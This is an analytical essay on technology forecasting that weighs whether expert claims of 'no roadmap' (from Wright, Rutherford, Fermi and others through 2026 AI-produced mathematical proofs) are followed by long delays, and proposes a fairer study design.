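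A complete list also achieves nothing unless somebody funds the work, as the American fusion planners of 1976 found. Virtual reality had a path too, since computers were predictably getting faster, but Evans notes that for decades the sensible course was to work on something else. Success didn't come immediately once the technology was ready, either. Gwern's *Timing Technology* quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the headset company Oculus, as saying that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

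Suppose a roadmap lists steps for reaching the target in ten years, with a 50 percent chance that the list is complete and, independently, a 50 percent chance that somebody funds every step. The plan then has at most a 25 percent chance of succeeding on schedule, and less if steps might take longer than expected.

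## Have “no roadmap” claims been followed by long delays?

Some have been followed by long delays and others by short ones. Machines took more than sixty years to translate as well as people after Bar-Hillel reported that no method existed, but the Wright brothers flew two years after one of them said flight was fifty years away. Such cases don't show how often each outcome happens, because people who argue about these claims usually choose cases for how they ended. No study seems to have measured the frequency, although mathematicians went through something like a test of it in 2026.

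### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord cites three cases in which a leading expert was pessimistic about a technology shortly before it arrived. Yudkowsky had already cited the same three.

In 1908 Wilbur Wright told a French flying club that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Aird (2020) points out in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that the only evidence is Wright's own account, given seven years later, which made the achievement sound more remarkable. Wright may have invented the story, embellished it over time or made the original remark in a moment of frustration. Even a sincere forecast would have been one private remark in years of work, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public.

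If Wright did make the remark, its date makes it quite likely that he was frustrated. In the summer of 1901, the brothers' new glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured wing shapes themselves. Wright would therefore have made the remark just after his approach to flight had failed, and he found a better one within months.

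Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said in 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from "the transformation of these atoms" was "talking moonshine". Ord writes that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning, but notes some debate over the timing and how much Szilard had worked out. Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to get power from atoms. Rutherford may have been trying to hide a potential weapon. Ord thinks such concealment would still be a reason to distrust what authorities say in public. Aird accepts this only for subjects on which experts have a motive to conceal their views.

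Szilard's idea was not yet a route to nuclear power because it needed an element that releases more than one neutron when one neutron strikes it. Nobody knew of a suitable element until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew, and no power station has ever run on them. Physicists first sustained a chain reaction in 1942, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951, so the delay was nine or eighteen years, depending on which event is the target.

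In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who was also there, replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi himself ran the first chain reaction in December 1942. Aird suggests that the forecast may have been well calibrated and only the wording misleading, though checking this would take a larger and fairly chosen set of Fermi's predictions. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying, about a year after the 1939 forecast, that fission power was fifty years off if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky did not keep the reference.

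### A hand-picked sample

Aird objects more generally that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose these cases because they supported their point. Someone looking for four clear failures would be almost as likely to find them if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if they were right 1 percent of the time. If experts had made 1,000 confident statements that some technology was impossible or far away, and 99 percent were right, there would still be ten failures to choose from.

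The supporting evidence is also weaker than its fame suggests. Ord says the list of eminent scientists who dismissed flight is a cliché, but gives no examples. Yudkowsky links to such a list, and Aird checked two of its quotations and found good support for only one. Yudkowsky correctly adds that most of the world learned of nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, but governments were keeping the work secret in wartime, and even Harry Truman did not hear of the American project until he became president.

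Three of Aird's readers defended the cases. One argued that if a famous dismissal can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict than Ord had suggested. Aird largely accepted this. Another said that a listener who hears "remote possibility" is misled whether the expert's estimate was bad or just badly worded. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as someone did with Fermi. A third doubted that these forecasts were more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and warned that anyone can find some reason not to count a failed forecast as a serious prediction.

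Kokotajlo made the best statistical reply, arguing that hand-picked cases are informative if there were few to pick from. If there have been only about 100 important technologies, and two of them, flight and nuclear weapons, caught almost everyone by surprise, then the share that did so is at least 2 percent, which is a sound but very low minimum.

Aird's doubts about the individual cases matter less for timing than for judging experts. Fermi, one of the best-informed people in the world, thought a chain reaction would probably not work, putting the chance at ten percent, and achieved one less than four years later. Whether or not his estimate was well calibrated, this is good evidence that a pessimistic expert can be close to success, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

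### Pessimism with and without good reasons

Muehlhauser has noticed that scientists will agree the future is very hard to predict, then confidently say that some difficult technology is more than fifty years away. He calls this overconfident pessimism. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should allow for both earlier and later dates, not only later ones. Muehlhauser thinks Wright focused so much on the difficulties that he mistook not knowing how to fly for knowing that flying was extremely hard.

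His remedy is to write down what one expects not to happen, with probabilities, and later check the results. Estimating the early and late ends of a range in separate steps also helps. When people give ranges they are 80 percent sure of, the truth typically falls inside only 30 to 40 percent of the time, but estimating the ends separately raised this to nearly 60 percent in one experiment. Muehlhauser originally accused the scientists he had talked to of overconfidence, but withdrew the charge because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out.

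One of Muehlhauser's examples supports the pessimists better than he suggests. In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya wrote that nobody could ever build a machine that draws probabilistic inferences. Judea Pearl's 1988 work made such machines practical. Pólya was wrong to say "never", but anyone who took his remark as a reason to expect a long wait would have been right, since it took 34 years. Another of Muehlhauser's quotations, Mortimer Taube's 1960 statement that machines "cannot play chess", proved to be a poor example when a reader looked it up. Taube meant that machines could not see and enjoy the game as people do, not that they could not choose good moves.

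*Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (Yudkowsky, 2013) looks for cases in which pessimists were wrong but had the better argument at the time. Its main candidate is Fermi's pessimism about a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction depended on U-235, a form of uranium that splits easily and makes up less than 1 percent of the natural metal. If there had been much less of it, every practical route to nuclear weapons might have failed, so Fermi may have been nearly right. Yudkowsky asked readers for more examples but excluded technologies that took more than about seventy years to arrive, since pessimism about those was hardly a mistake.

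Most of the replies, such as continental drift, concerned facts about nature rather than technologies. The closest match was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the 1930s Lev Landau and others calculated that flat crystals of this kind would be unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. One reader noted that a free sheet does curl up, as the theory implies, and that the pessimists had forgotten that a sheet could rest on a backing. If so, a careful person could have caught their error. Still, a pessimistic claim backed by a calculation held for almost seventy years, which barely satisfies Yudkowsky's time limit.

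### Pessimists who were right, and optimists who were late

People rarely collect the statements of pessimists who turned out to be right. Anyone who saw no way to settle the Riemann hypothesis in 1900, 1950 or 2000, and so expected to wait more than ten years, was correct. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told a reporter that human-level AI would require conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and expected it to take five to 500 years. Few "no roadmap" claims include a range, and the width of this one reflected how little the missing ideas revealed about the date. Almost fifty years later, his range is still consistent with the facts.

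An apparent roadmap has often not prevented long delays. Gelman and Palko's *We’re putting together a list of big, high profile goals* lists goals that proved much harder than people around 1970 had expected. Palko's examples are a cure for cancer, fusion reactors, artificial intelligence and artificial hearts. Readers added gene therapy, cheap nuclear electricity and mass hypersonic travel, and one recalled claiming in 1995 that simulations would solve protein folding within ten years. Gelman and Palko think earlier success misled people. Engineers had needed only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that fitted in a submarine, so a decade seemed reasonable for fusion too.

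Their list has the opposite bias to Ord's, because they asked only for goals that ran late. One reader objected that agriculture and computing had done better than people expected. The list also includes at least one doubtful failure. In 1964 the US National Institutes of Health set out to put an artificial heart into a person by the end of the decade, and Palko counts the target as missed. But in April 1969 surgeons in Houston implanted one that kept a patient alive for about 64 hours until a transplant. The program missed its target if the heart had to last, but the goal as Palko quotes it did not require that.

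### What the systematic studies measured

Studies that collect many forecasts avoid some of this bias. The most relevant, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single date, then compared the predicted waits.

Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions, a slightly larger share. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that experts showed no sign of special skill. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

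This is good evidence that experts disagreed widely, but it reveals almost nothing about "no roadmap" claims. The database contains some, such as the physicist David Deutsch's argument that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge works, but Armstrong and Sotala put them in a separate category and left them for later papers. People who make such claims usually give no date, so they can't be included in a study of dates.

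It helps to distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, as in building a faster chip, and people outside a project can often predict it reasonably well. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, so its date needs a much wider margin of error. A "no roadmap" claim is in effect a claim that the remaining work is mostly insight. On this view, it should widen the range of forecast dates more than it moves them later.

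Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their sources and found that famous optimistic statements can be as unreliable as famous pessimistic ones. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups of people, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts would.

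The earliest expert survey he found avoids the problem of quotation. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would match adult human intelligence. About 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50. The fifty years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right. Nobody asked for their reasons, which may have been slow computers, scarce money or missing ideas.

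A third kind of study checks a list of forecasts after its deadline. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 expected innovations. Albright later had a panel score the list, and the panel judged about 45 percent of it accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examines how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even odds give or take a factor of five, a range of about 17 to 83 percent. They presumably gave everything on the main list more than 83 percent.

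Many of the forecasts were vague, and no other experts of the time rated the same list, so part of the gap may come from the wording. But the gap is large, and it concerns innovations that well-informed people expected, so believing that a route existed was not enough to get the date right. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. These are the closest thing in any of these studies to a set of pessimistic claims chosen before anyone knew the outcome, but Albright's panel scored only the 100.

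### Mathematics in 2026

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. They took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved. The proof came 14 years later, 17 months after Tao remarked that nobody had a serious proposal.

There was some warning shortly before the announcement. The hypothesis is that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of a function connected with the primes, all lie exactly on one line. For more than a century, mathematicians could show only that each lies less than 1/2 from it. By October 2026 an AI system had proved that they are at most 3/8 away, so Tao's remark was out-of-date evidence by November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, recalls a dinner the night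 before the announcement at which someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years off. He mentioned the October result and advised against being sure.

Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves. If the target is an explanation that people understand, mathematicians have not yet reached it.

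VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent, followed three days later. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of picking a number from every row with no two in the same column. The better-known determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, which allows shortcuts. The conjecture is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size n.

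Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running research program that directly targeted the relation between the permanent and the determinant, was a partial roadmap. But Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that neither Anthropic's proof nor the one OpenAI released later that day uses it. Both end with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Anthropic showed that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as e raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, since nᵏ is e raised to k log n. A forecaster who had estimated when Mulmuley's program would succeed would have been tracking the wrong approach.

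The next day OpenAI proved that the number of steps in the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, where ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the greater surprise is that anyone could prove ω to be above 2 at all. He had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

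In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) reports a conversation on September 1 with Lance Fortnow, his co-blogger. They agreed that AI might not solve one of the Millennium Prize problems "for a while". On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved one. As with Wright, the evidence is a private remark that the speaker reported after the event, but Gasarch did so within two weeks.

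Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also reports three forecasts he made about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. In 2006 he thought someone would prove it by 2011, in 2016 he thought someone would prove it by 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI included a proof among 372 results it released on October 6, 2026. Aaronson (2026) describes the release in *The Mathocalypse*. Gasarch's first forecast was about four times too short, his second was right with less than three months to spare, and his third was more than ten times too long.

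Gasarch's reasoning about the Erdős–Turán conjecture, another from the same release, shows why. The conjecture says that a set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length if the sum of its reciprocals is infinite. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved it for runs of three in 2020. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch says he thought people might manage runs of four but nothing longer. He expected the approach he knew of to go one step further, but OpenAI's proof covers every length.

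These surprises are strong evidence that experts can misjudge how close a solution is, but they should not count as half a dozen independent cases, because they all resulted from AI systems becoming much better at mathematics within about a year. They are also a selected group, since mathematicians have said they see no route to many other problems, most of which were not solved in 2026.

### The open case of P versus NP

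P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Nearly everyone in the field expects the answer to be no (P ≠ NP).

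Fortnow believes that too, and does not think he will see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks researchers have no good approaches, and compares using language models on the problem to asking cavemen to get to the moon. His main reason is that a proof would have to show that every possible efficient method fails. A month earlier, before the Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, he wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. He still thought P versus NP needed techniques that AI would not find on its own.

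Aaronson, by contrast, has become more optimistic. On November 24 he wrote that nobody could know whether a proof would come in a day or a year. The next day, after the result on multiplying tables, he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far. He gives a 96 percent probability that P ≠ NP, but no probability that it will be proved by any particular date.

Fortnow's main reason is weaker than it was a month ago, because two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Such a proof also has to rule out every efficient method, though only among methods that add and multiply. A reader of Fortnow's post made a similar point about the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. Someone could once have called it hopeless because a proof must rule out every denser arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it. The same reader argued that AI may soon do centuries' worth of research in months, so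 Fortnow's confidence amounts to predicting that humans working alone would fail for centuries.

Known barriers are a better argument for a long wait. Researchers have proved that whole families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP. In one such result, every computer gets instant answers to some fixed set of questions. P equals NP for some sets but not for others, so any proof that would work regardless of the set must fail. A named obstacle like this makes a "no roadmap" claim stronger, though Aaronson thinks diagonalization helped the VP ≠ VNP proofs get past a related barrier.

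Aaronson infers that a proof of P ≠ NP is closer because AI has proved something he had thought almost as hard. But he may have overestimated the difficulty of that problem, in which case its proof is weaker evidence about P ≠ NP. Both explanations are probably partly right. A forecaster should consider a proof of P ≠ NP in the next few years more likely than before November but still allow for decades, since neither expert's statement supports a narrow range.

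### How often are the delays long?

The table shows the pessimistic claims that have reasonably clear dates. For fusion it shows a roadmap instead, because forecasters disagreed mostly about money and engineering, and less about whether anyone could list the steps.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind of claim | Outcome | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, 1901 | People will not fly for 50 years | No visible path | First flight in 1903 | 2 years |
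| Rutherford, 1933 | Power from atoms is "moonshine" | Close to impossible | Chain reaction in 1942, electricity in 1951 | 9 or 18 years |
| Fermi, 1939 | A chain reaction has a 10% chance | Probably impossible | Chain reaction in 1942 | Under 4 years |
| Bar-Hillel, 1952 | No method exists for accurate automatic translation | Missing ingredient | Disputed success in 2018 | 66 years |
| Pólya, 1954 | Machines can never draw probabilistic inferences | Impossible | Practical methods in 1988 | 34 years |
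| US fusion planners, 1976 | A demonstration plant in 1998, if funded | Roadmap | No plant, and the money never came | 50 years so far |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Human-level AI needs breakthroughs and 5 to 500 years | Missing ingredient | Open | 49 years so far |
| AlQuraishi, 2018 | Protein scores will not keep rising without new ideas | Missing ingredient | AlphaFold2 in 2020 | 2 years |
| National Academies, 2019 | Breaking RSA-2048 within a decade would be "highly unexpected" | Known steps that nobody can yet complete | Open | 7 years so far |
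| Tao, June 2025 | Nobody has a serious proposal for the Riemann hypothesis | No visible path | Proof in November 2026 | 17 months |
| Fortnow, December 2026 | No good approach to P versus NP, and no proof in his lifetime | No visible path | Open | None yet |

Excluding the fusion plan, eight of the claims are old enough, or were settled quickly enough, to show whether success came within ten years. It did in five cases, or four if Rutherford's target was electricity. But a rate of 50 or 63 percent would be meaningless, since all five short delays are in the table because people remembered the claim when it failed. Hardly anyone quotes a computer scientist who saw no route to proving P ≠ NP in 1990, although that person has been right for 36 years. The table is also too small to show whether one kind of claim is right more often than another.

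Choosing statements at random would create the opposite bias, because experts have more years in which to make pessimistic statements about problems that take longer to solve. Suppose experts say every year that they see no way to solve either of two problems, and that one takes 100 years to solve and the other 8. Of the 108 statements, 90 come more than ten years before a solution, so 83 percent precede a long delay, even though only one of the two problems took a long time.

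A fair study would count each target once. Researchers could choose a date, such as January 1, 1980, and list the targets people were pursuing then. For each target, they would find the latest survey article or expert interview from before that date, and someone who did not know the outcomes would record whether it said that nobody knew a route, and why. Other researchers would then look up when, if ever, each target was reached, and use the method AI Impacts used for conjectures to include targets that are still open.

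The study also needs targets about which experts made no such claim. Hard problems usually take a long time, so a long average delay after "no roadmap" claims would prove little by itself. If people reached 20 percent of the targets with the claim within ten years and 35 percent of the others, researchers would need about 135 targets in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

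Mathematics would be the easiest place to start, because AI Impacts has already collected the dates of many conjectures and the outcomes are rarely disputed. A researcher would mainly have to add what experts had said about each conjecture. The result might not apply to fusion plants or quantum computers, which also need money and machinery, so someone would have to repeat the work with a list of technologies. Kahn and Wiener's three lists from 1967 would be a reasonable first choice, since they include innovations the two men considered likely, uncertain and out of reach.
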